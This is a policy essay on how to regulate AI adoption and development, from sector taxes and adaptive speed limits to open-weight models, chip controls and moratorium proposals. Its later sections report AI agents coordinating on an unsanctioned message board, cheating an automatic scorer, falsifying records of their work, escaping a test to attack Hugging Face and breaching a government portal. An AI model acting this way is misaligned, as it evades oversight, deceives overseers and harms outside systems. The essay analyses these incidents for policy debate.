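In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be terrible for democracy and still profitable for social media companies.

Suppose a disaster would do yearly damage of 4 in social media, of which the companies would bear 1.2, and 2 in medicine, of which hospitals would bear 1.8. If the threshold for waiting is yearly damage of 2.75, hospitals should adopt now and social media companies should wait. But after allowing for their own risk, adopting is worth about 0.39 a year to the social media companies and only 0.24 to the hospitals. A uniform tax of 0.3 would therefore stop only the hospitals, and any uniform tax high enough to stop the social media companies would stop the hospitals too.

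Separate taxes solve this. In the model, each tax equals the expected damage that the company ignores, which is 0.7 for social media and 0.05 for hospitals. A simpler policy is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date and let the rest decide for themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this with the EU AI Act, which has stricter rules for high-risk uses such as employment and critical infrastructure.

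To write sector rules, regulators need to know which sectors are most dangerous, and the Collingridge dilemma suggests that they often won't know early on. They can still make reasonable guesses, since a mistake in a power station is worse than a bad film recommendation. Sector rules are less useful when the harm isn't tied to a sector. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule about their use in hospitals or banks wouldn't have stopped them.

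### Learning by using the technology

In the model above, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption and gets a very different answer. In his main model, people discover harms only through real use, and the chance of discovery rises with the share of people who use the technology.

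Suppose that an AI tutor would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two years if every school used it, but that there is a 28% chance that it also does damage of 4 a year. The expected result in the first year is

1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12,

so schools shouldn't use it if they can't learn anything. If one year of use in every school would reveal the harm, and schools could then drop the tutor, they have a 72% chance of finding that it is safe and gaining another 1 in the second year. Ignoring discounting, the total is −0.12 + 0.72 = 0.6, and trying the tutor is worthwhile. In general, schools should try it if the chance of harm is below 40%, whereas without learning the limit would be 25%.

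If schools can't drop the tutor, adopting it everywhere is worth −0.24, because the harm continues for a second year. The best choice in this example is to try the tutor in about 43% of schools first, then adopt it in the others only if no harm has appeared. This gives a small expected gain of 0.03.

Gans compares adoption in the first period with what it would be if nobody could learn. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm even without learning more.

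| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| By waiting or testing in a laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Adopting a technology to learn about its harms is a good policy when those harms would be moderate, but a bad one when they would be catastrophic, even if reversible. If the damage were 1,000 times the yearly benefit, the chance of harm would have to be below 0.2% for adoption to be worthwhile. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, and doesn't offer the model as a guide to extinction risk.

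I think the model also exaggerates how widely a technology must be used before its harms can be discovered. It treats the chance of discovering a harm as equal to the share of people using the technology, so a trial in 1% of schools would have only a 1% chance of finding a problem. But the Sierra Leone trial, with 1,763 students, could measure the effect of an AI tutor because it had a comparison group. For harms to individual users, we can learn more from a small, well-designed trial than from millions of people using a product when nobody tracks the effects.

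Other harms appear only when many people use a system. If every large employer buys the same hiring software, an applicant it scores unfairly may be rejected by all of them, and a trial at one company wouldn't reveal that. Gans similarly argues that laboratory tests can miss how people change their behaviour around a technology. A widely used technology is also likely to be entrenched, so the harms that most require learning by use are often the hardest to reverse.

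Gans's practical advice is more cautious than the model might suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, to find harms early enough to limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose something similar for individual AI systems. The regulator would first choose between immediate release and a restricted test. After a test, it would decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

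When adoption is reversible and people learn about a technology by using it, reducing a harm also makes it less valuable to discover that harm quickly. For example, a school that already supervises its exams loses less by finding out late that students cheat with chatbots. Gans also favours funding several different approaches to AI, so that society can switch to another if the main one proves harmful.

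### A speed limit that adapts

Real societies learn both by using a technology and by waiting. A chatbot might make people lonelier only after several years, and researchers might notice only if many people had used it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model of one company and one regulator. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up its technology, and it can never scale back down. Scale could stand for the computing power used in training or the number of users.

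The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it gets an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much risk the company is willing to take, so the regulator looks for a policy that works as well as possible in the worst case.

The best policy in this sense is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period, based on what it knows at the time. The company can choose any scale up to that maximum without tax or penalty. If tests go well, the regulator can allow rapid growth, and if they go badly, it can stop growth.

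An example helps to show why this works. Suppose that the next step would gain society 10 if the technology is safe and cost it 10 if it is dangerous, and that the company would get all of the gain but bear only 2 of the loss. Society should take the step only if the chance that it is safe is above 50%. The company will want to go ahead whenever the chance is above

2 ÷ (10 + 2) ≈ 17%.

If the company privately learns that the chance is only 10%, it will stop on its own, as society would want, so the regulator shouldn't interfere with a company that chooses to go slower than the limit. If the company thinks the chance is 30%, it will want to continue when society would prefer it to stop. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) calls this "weak optimism". A hard limit protects against it, but an ordinary tax may not, because the company might still be hopeful enough to pay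 it and continue.

Under the model's assumptions, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with the best worst-case guarantee that the regulator would always have reason to keep. This matters because a company can ignore a threatened policy if it expects that the regulator will no longer want to carry it out next year. The adaptive limit also remains the best policy if slower growth gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

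Such a limit is a form of pacing, and the result gives some support to proposals like Amodei's, but it doesn't establish how low the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 request for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI models hadn't caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote that in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. An adaptive limit should respond to such an incident, though the model doesn't establish whether growth should slow slightly or stop.

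The argument is weaker if a company can easily scale its technology back down, because going too fast then does less lasting damage. It can also fail if companies are more cautious than society would like. A hospital supplier that fears lawsuits might keep a useful diagnostic tool off the market, and a speed limit would not lead it to release the tool. The argument also depends on the worst-case standard, since a regulator who had a good idea of what companies knew might do better on average with another policy.

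The penalty for exceeding the limit also has to be large enough to deter companies. In the model, it is infinite. A fine as small as those in California's SB 53 would hardly deter a company that expected to earn $1 billion by going over the limit. And because the model has only one company, it doesn't cover what happens if a competitor in another country ignores the limit and takes the company's customers.

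## Enforcement across rival firms, downloadable models and countries

Even if a regulator sets a sensible speed limit for AI and the leading company obeys it, a rival may break the limit and take that company's customers. Someone may download a nearly as capable model that no developer controls, or another country may set no limit at all. Good safeguards and a moratorium can both fail in these ways, though not always to the same degree.

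### Rivalry between developers

A company that adds a safeguard pays for it and annoys some customers, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that keeping users' data for 30 days to catch misuse "carries real costs for us with customers".

Suppose that two similar companies are each considering a safeguard that costs $10 million a year to run. If only one adopts it, customers worth $50 million a year in profit move to the other. A serious incident would turn the public against both companies, whichever caused it. The expected loss from this is $30 million each if neither has the safeguard, $15 million each if one does, and nothing if both do. One company's yearly result, in millions of dollars, is then:

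| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts the safeguard | −10 | −75 |
| Company doesn't | +35 | −30 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $45 million better off without the safeguard. The rival is in the same position, so both go without it and lose $30 million each, when they could have lost only $10 million each.

Amodei thinks competition can also work the other way, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the example, both companies would adopt the safeguard if adopting it alone won a company staff and customers worth more than $45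 million a year from the other. A fine of more than $45 million would also work, but California's maximum for frontier developers is $1 million per violation.

This is Amodei's account of his own company, and a competitor can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Some practices have spread. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. But governments were also asking for these documents. Britain requested safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit the following May. It is hard to tell how much competition for staff contributed to the spread.

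Companies have also dropped or weakened commitments. In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and its executives cited global competition for AI leadership. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

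These are only a few cases, but they suggest a pattern. Companies copied the fairly easy practice of publishing a framework, and weakened promises that could have put them at a big disadvantage if competitors didn't make them too.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay will matter much more if competitors copy it. Amodei also admits to a tension in his strategy: a company has the most influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

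Rivalry weakens a voluntary pause more than a voluntary safeguard. A company that skips a filter may win a few customers, while one that keeps training during its competitors' pause could win most of the market. A law that binds every competitor can solve this problem for both, at least within one country. Mitigation also includes measures that don't depend on AI developers, such as banks checking for unusual payments, which they have reason to do whichever developer is ahead.

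### Copies that nobody can recall

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order about its two strongest models and disabled them for every customer the same day, which nobody could do with an open-weight model.

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can repair a weak safeguard for every user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies still work and their owners can pass them on. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these controls as permanent.

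Users can often remove a downloaded model's refusals, but the institute's testers hardly needed to. One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when they asked again a few times.

The danger depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI tracks this too, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its recent estimates. They vary with the skill that researchers measure:

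| Published in 2026 | Source | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months on average |
| July | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The October figure is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). The two groups use different tests, so this figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. On AISI's tests, the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that this result was no basis for predicting whether open models would match the large jump in hacking skill that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

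An open model apparently did so, on at least one task, by September. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Their Republican chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, and conclude that nobody should still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A lag of five months is close enough to Epoch AI's six or seven that defenders should plan for either.

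Suppose that defenders need 12 months to prepare for a new hacking capability and start on the day a closed model with that capability comes out. If an open model matches it after 6 or 7 months, they are exposed for

12 − 7 = 5 months or 12 − 6 = 6 months.

A hospital that first spends 3 months finding the money is exposed for 8 or 9 months. If every new generation of models requires another 12 months of work, defenders will always be 5 or 6 months behind. To keep up, they would have to cut their preparation time almost in half, or concentrate on work that helps against many generations, such as installing fixes faster.

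Speed matters even after a flaw has been fixed. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received them, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Criminals are also using open models. According to public reports cited by the House chairmen, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

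### What openness gives people

A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone. A company can adapt one to an unusual task and pay only for the computing. Researchers can study a model's parameters directly, which some kinds of safety research require. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

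Low prices are a large part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The House chairmen found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. They also found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

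IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Chinese models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and uses one to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and thinks it could take six months to replace one that is embedded in a larger system. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor guide to how many other companies use the models. Running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk that customers' data will go to China.

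The chairmen compare this to Huawei. A House committee warned about the company's network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Beijing can't switch off a copy that Airbnb has already downloaded, which AISI counts as a benefit of open models, but Airbnb would still depend on Chinese developers for the next version. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen want a competitive American open-weight model, which would reduce this dependence but wouldn't prevent misuse, because criminals could strip its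 safeguards too. The chairmen say that doing this to Zhipu's model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

The US government has few ways to control such releases. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left it little room to regulate open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The controls have to apply before a model is published, for example to the chips that developers need to train it.

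A moratorium on training wouldn't recall existing copies either. It could prevent stronger ones, but only if it covered the companies that publish their weights, and many of the best of these are Chinese. If American companies stopped for six months while everyone else continued at the same pace, a lag of 6 or 7 months behind them would almost disappear. The lag might shrink more slowly if, as the House chairmen say, much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, because there would be no new American models to copy. Downloadable models therefore undermine both the safeguards that developers operate and any halt that leaves out some countries. They weaken defences such as bank checks and DNA screening much less.

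### How voluntary testing came to resemble licensing

The US government gained considerable influence over AI releases in 2026 without a new law from Congress. On 2 June, after Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could hack, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes its main provisions. Security agencies would build a classified test of models' hacking skills and design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joined could give the government up to 30 days' access before a release, and the government would help select the "trusted partners" who got the model early. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

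Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon used it to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It said the letter ordering the suspension gave no details of the danger, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

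The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Fable 5 returned the next day. Some users complained that it now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

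The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets it. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Commentators with different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order in June as creating a system of involuntary approval.

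Officials finished the AI testing framework in August but haven't published it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's cyber office declined around November to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Next Web reports that the framework doesn't cover open models.

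The June order against Anthropic had some of the qualities that mitigation needs. The government acted three days after the release, over a specific risk, and let the models return once the company had made changes. But Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified that. Secrecy also keeps good practice from spreading, because developers can't build to a standard they haven't seen, and it makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

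The same powers most affect developers that keep control of their models. An official can order Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, but no single company could carry out that order for an equally capable model already on thousands of private computers.

A moratorium would need even more authority over developers, and for longer. If courts or companies doubted that a president had the power to suspend one model for three weeks, they would have more reason to resist an order to stop training for a year.

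### Washington against the states

Six months before the June order, Trump signed another order meant to discourage state AI laws. According to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025), it lets the Attorney General sue states over AI rules he considers unconstitutional and attaches conditions to some federal funding. It also directs White House advisers to seek a federal law that would override state ones, though the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the order's final version limits what such a law should cover.

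One of the administration's complaints is that companies face a "patchwork" of state rules. This has some merit, since California and New York, for example, set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a company that always reports within a day can meet both. An executive order can't repeal state laws, which only Congress or the courts can override. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), was certain that states would challenge any concrete steps to carry out the order. Until Congress or the courts settle the dispute, companies have a reason to put off spending on rules that may not last. If the administration won and Congress passed nothing, the country would lose some of its most important published rules for frontier models and keep a framework that the public can't read.

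This dispute is a more direct threat to mitigation than to a moratorium. A single state can usefully regulate companion chatbots or hiring software, because its law protects its residents wherever the developer is based. A state that banned large training runs would mostly move them to other states, so supporters of a halt need at least a national law anyway.

### Chips in other countries

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use such chips remotely by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in November 2026 to stop this workaround (BIS, 2026).

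Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works. Since 19 November, anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

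12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting work among them. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

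The rule could slow some open-weight developers considerably. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If every leading Chinese developer went from releasing every six months to every twelve, new capabilities would come out about three months later on average. That would help the defenders who need 12 months, but many would still not be ready in time.

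Chips are probably the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, which weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that there is no comparable physical bottleneck. Few companies can make the best chips, and training a frontier model takes a great many. A government could use chip controls to enforce a safety standard, a speed limit or a halt. But the United States took four years to restrict remote access to chips, and the rule depends on exporters knowing who will use them. China can also make more of its own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

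Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip controls while working with China on safety, and he welcomes a new hotline for reporting AI incidents between the two countries. A hotline could help with mitigation even if the governments agree on little else, since each can use a warning to protect its own hospitals and banks. A moratorium would require both to stop something valuable and believe that the other had stopped too. People can already run GLM-5.3 on hardware they own, so neither a hotline nor chip controls affect it.

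## Moratorium proposals and the arguments for and against them

Proposals to halt AI development range from a six-month pause at a few laboratories to a treaty that could last for decades. They differ in what they would stop, what would end the halt, and how anyone would check compliance.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the halt | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (March 2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Time: at least six months | It asked for a verifiable pause but gave no method |
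| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | No method given |
| Draft international agreement (November 2025) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Governments' judgment that the main dangers are under control, possibly after decades | Tracking chips, inspecting data centres, interviewing researchers |
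| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | Superintelligence, and for a time all "advanced" AI development | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new agency has working rules | The agency would monitor developers |
| "Hardwired" pause (November 2026) | Making chips that can train models | Indefinite | New chips could only run approved models |
| Data-centre moratoria | New construction | A date, or new laws | Construction is hard to hide |

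More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter. It set a minimum length for the pause, but no test that a model had to pass before training resumed. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, set conditions instead of a time limit in its 2025 statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep superintelligence under control.

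Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose such a prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The ban would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. California's SB 53, by comparison, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶, a hundred times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

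Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much weaker requirement than greatly exceeding human ability at virtually everything, and a court might decide that some models already on sale meet it. On the same day, two other members of Congress introduced a far milder bill with voluntary guidelines for AI agents, as Common Dreams reports.

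David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, proposes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that manufacturers stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. A thief or smuggler couldn't use one to build a stronger model.

Local moratoria on data centres are a much less precise tool. Many towns want them because of electricity prices and water use, and a developer who can't build in one town may build in the next. Krueger notes that the industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres in November, and he thinks voters really want a pause on AI itself. They were not voting on a pause, although he also cites polls in which most Americans favour one. A separate federal bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt data centre construction nationwide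 until Congress passed AI laws. Gizmodo reports that these laws would have to include government approval of AI systems before release. Companies could still train new models in their existing data centres.

Most of these proposals would leave today's models in use, so they would do little about fake nudes, AI-written scams or biased hiring software. The argument for a long halt concerns future systems and has four premises: the danger is grave and irreversible, safeguards won't be ready, no reliable warning will come, and governments can enforce a halt.

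### A danger that nobody could undo

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most AI catastrophes, including wars and engineered diseases. They worry most about an AI system permanently taking control away from people, because nobody could correct that mistake. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments demand strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry.

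Survey estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary with the question asked. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such probabilities have no real basis. Their objection applies to all of these estimates, which are opinions, but it applies equally to a confident estimate of one in a million.

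The obvious cost of a halt is the benefits it would delay. Suppose that a 20-year halt held up medical advances that would have saved 2 million lives a year, or 40 million in total. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

40 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.5 percentage points.

A halt would easily be worthwhile if it halved a 10% risk, but not if it halved a 0.5% risk. Counting future generations would make the case for a halt much stronger. A critic who accepts that the danger is at least a few per cent therefore has to argue mainly that a halt wouldn't reduce it, or that a less burdensome measure would reduce it just as well.

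### Whether safeguards would be ready

An AI model's goals come from training, which sets billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret well enough to know how the model will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that developers haven't solved much easier problems, such as preventing jailbreaks or stopping models from cheating on tasks. They doubt that resilience would be enough, since at least one new technology will probably be cheap to attack with and too hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may strike first, as they nearly did with PHP.

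Some AI companies hope to use AI to do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that systems good enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They concede that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

Under their own plan, one possible condition for ending the halt is a years-long record of solving alignment problems. But they expect the hardest of these problems to appear only in very capable systems, which the agreement would forbid. The record would have to come from weaker models, and governments would have little idea whether it applied to stronger ones. Ending the halt could then mean taking much the same gamble as not starting it, although with better science and more careful supervision.

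A short pause is better suited to fixing known faults than to learning how to align a superintelligence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on new models for two weeks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, it used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and extend its monitoring.

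### What the 2026 incidents warned of

Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, governments also have to police how people use it, which is much more intrusive than policing training. Supporters of mitigation reply that smaller failures will come first and give people time to act. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents are the best evidence so far on this disagreement.

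In July, OpenAI was testing agents that it meant to keep apart. An investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents used the board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

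Some agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done. More than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts contained deliberately false output, though the cases the investigators saw were all easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigators had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, so they didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the case who say that OpenAI didn't notice the attack for a week. Sanders's office puts the delay at nearly two weeks. There had also been an earlier sign of trouble. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

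The other incident took even longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that the responsible agency uses for tips from the public. Staff there found the message about a day and a half later, and it took nine days from the email for the news to reach the prime minister's office. That makes

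54 + 29 + 9 = 92 days

from the breach to the prime minister's office. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, reports the prime minister's anger at the company's late notice. But the biggest delay came before anyone at OpenAI had recorded the breach. A 15-day deadline for reporting, like California's, would have saved only 14 of the 92 days.

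People who favour mitigation can see both incidents as correctable warnings. The damage was small, OpenAI eventually found the Medicare breach itself, and after July it paused training, improved its monitoring and gave outside investigators access to its records. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for tools to coordinate such pacing across companies and countries. Two weeks later, Sanders's office complained in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that no leading company had taken meaningful steps to keep its promises to stop if safeguards fell behind. This complaint is too harsh on OpenAI, although a two-week break is much less than a halt.

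Supporters of a moratorium see the Hugging Face attack as a failure of containment, because the AI agents escaped from a test that was supposed to reveal dangers safely. Axios reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers don't think better security alone will solve this as agents improve. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act without waiting for another warning.

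The incidents do disprove the simplest version of the premise, that no warning will come. They don't settle whether the next failure will also be small. Suppose that there was a 90% chance of an incident like July's if AI failures grow gradually, and a 60% chance if they jump from minor to catastrophic. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now believe in gradual growth with a probability of

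0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

That is only a small change, because people on both sides expected something like this to happen.

The time people take to notice a failure is more informative. People can correct a failure only if they find it, report it and respond before the damage becomes permanent. A delay of 92 days was harmless for Medicare statistics, but it would be far too long for the network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears. The July agents made little effort to hide from people. If later agents hide better, developers could find fewer incidents even as the danger grows. So a fall in reported incidents would be reassuring only if outsiders had tested whether the developer's monitoring catches agents that try to hide.

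### Checking that everyone has stopped

It is much easier to check whether someone is training a large model than whether someone has had a good idea. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have a great deal of it. Under the draft agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the limit in

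10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 125 million seconds,

or about four years. Anyone breaking the rule in secret would need far more chips, and large numbers of chips use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

This protection weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the four-year run would take less than two months. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblowers.

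Hidden chips are another problem. Krueger and his colleagues estimate that governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. If the world has 20 million, each as fast as an H100, the last 0.1% would be 20,000 chips. A government that gathered them all in a secret data centre could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. The missing chips would probably have many different owners, but the risk depends on how many a single cheat can collect, so locating 99.9% may not be enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly warns that inspectors who monitor declared chips can't rule out research and training in secret data centres.

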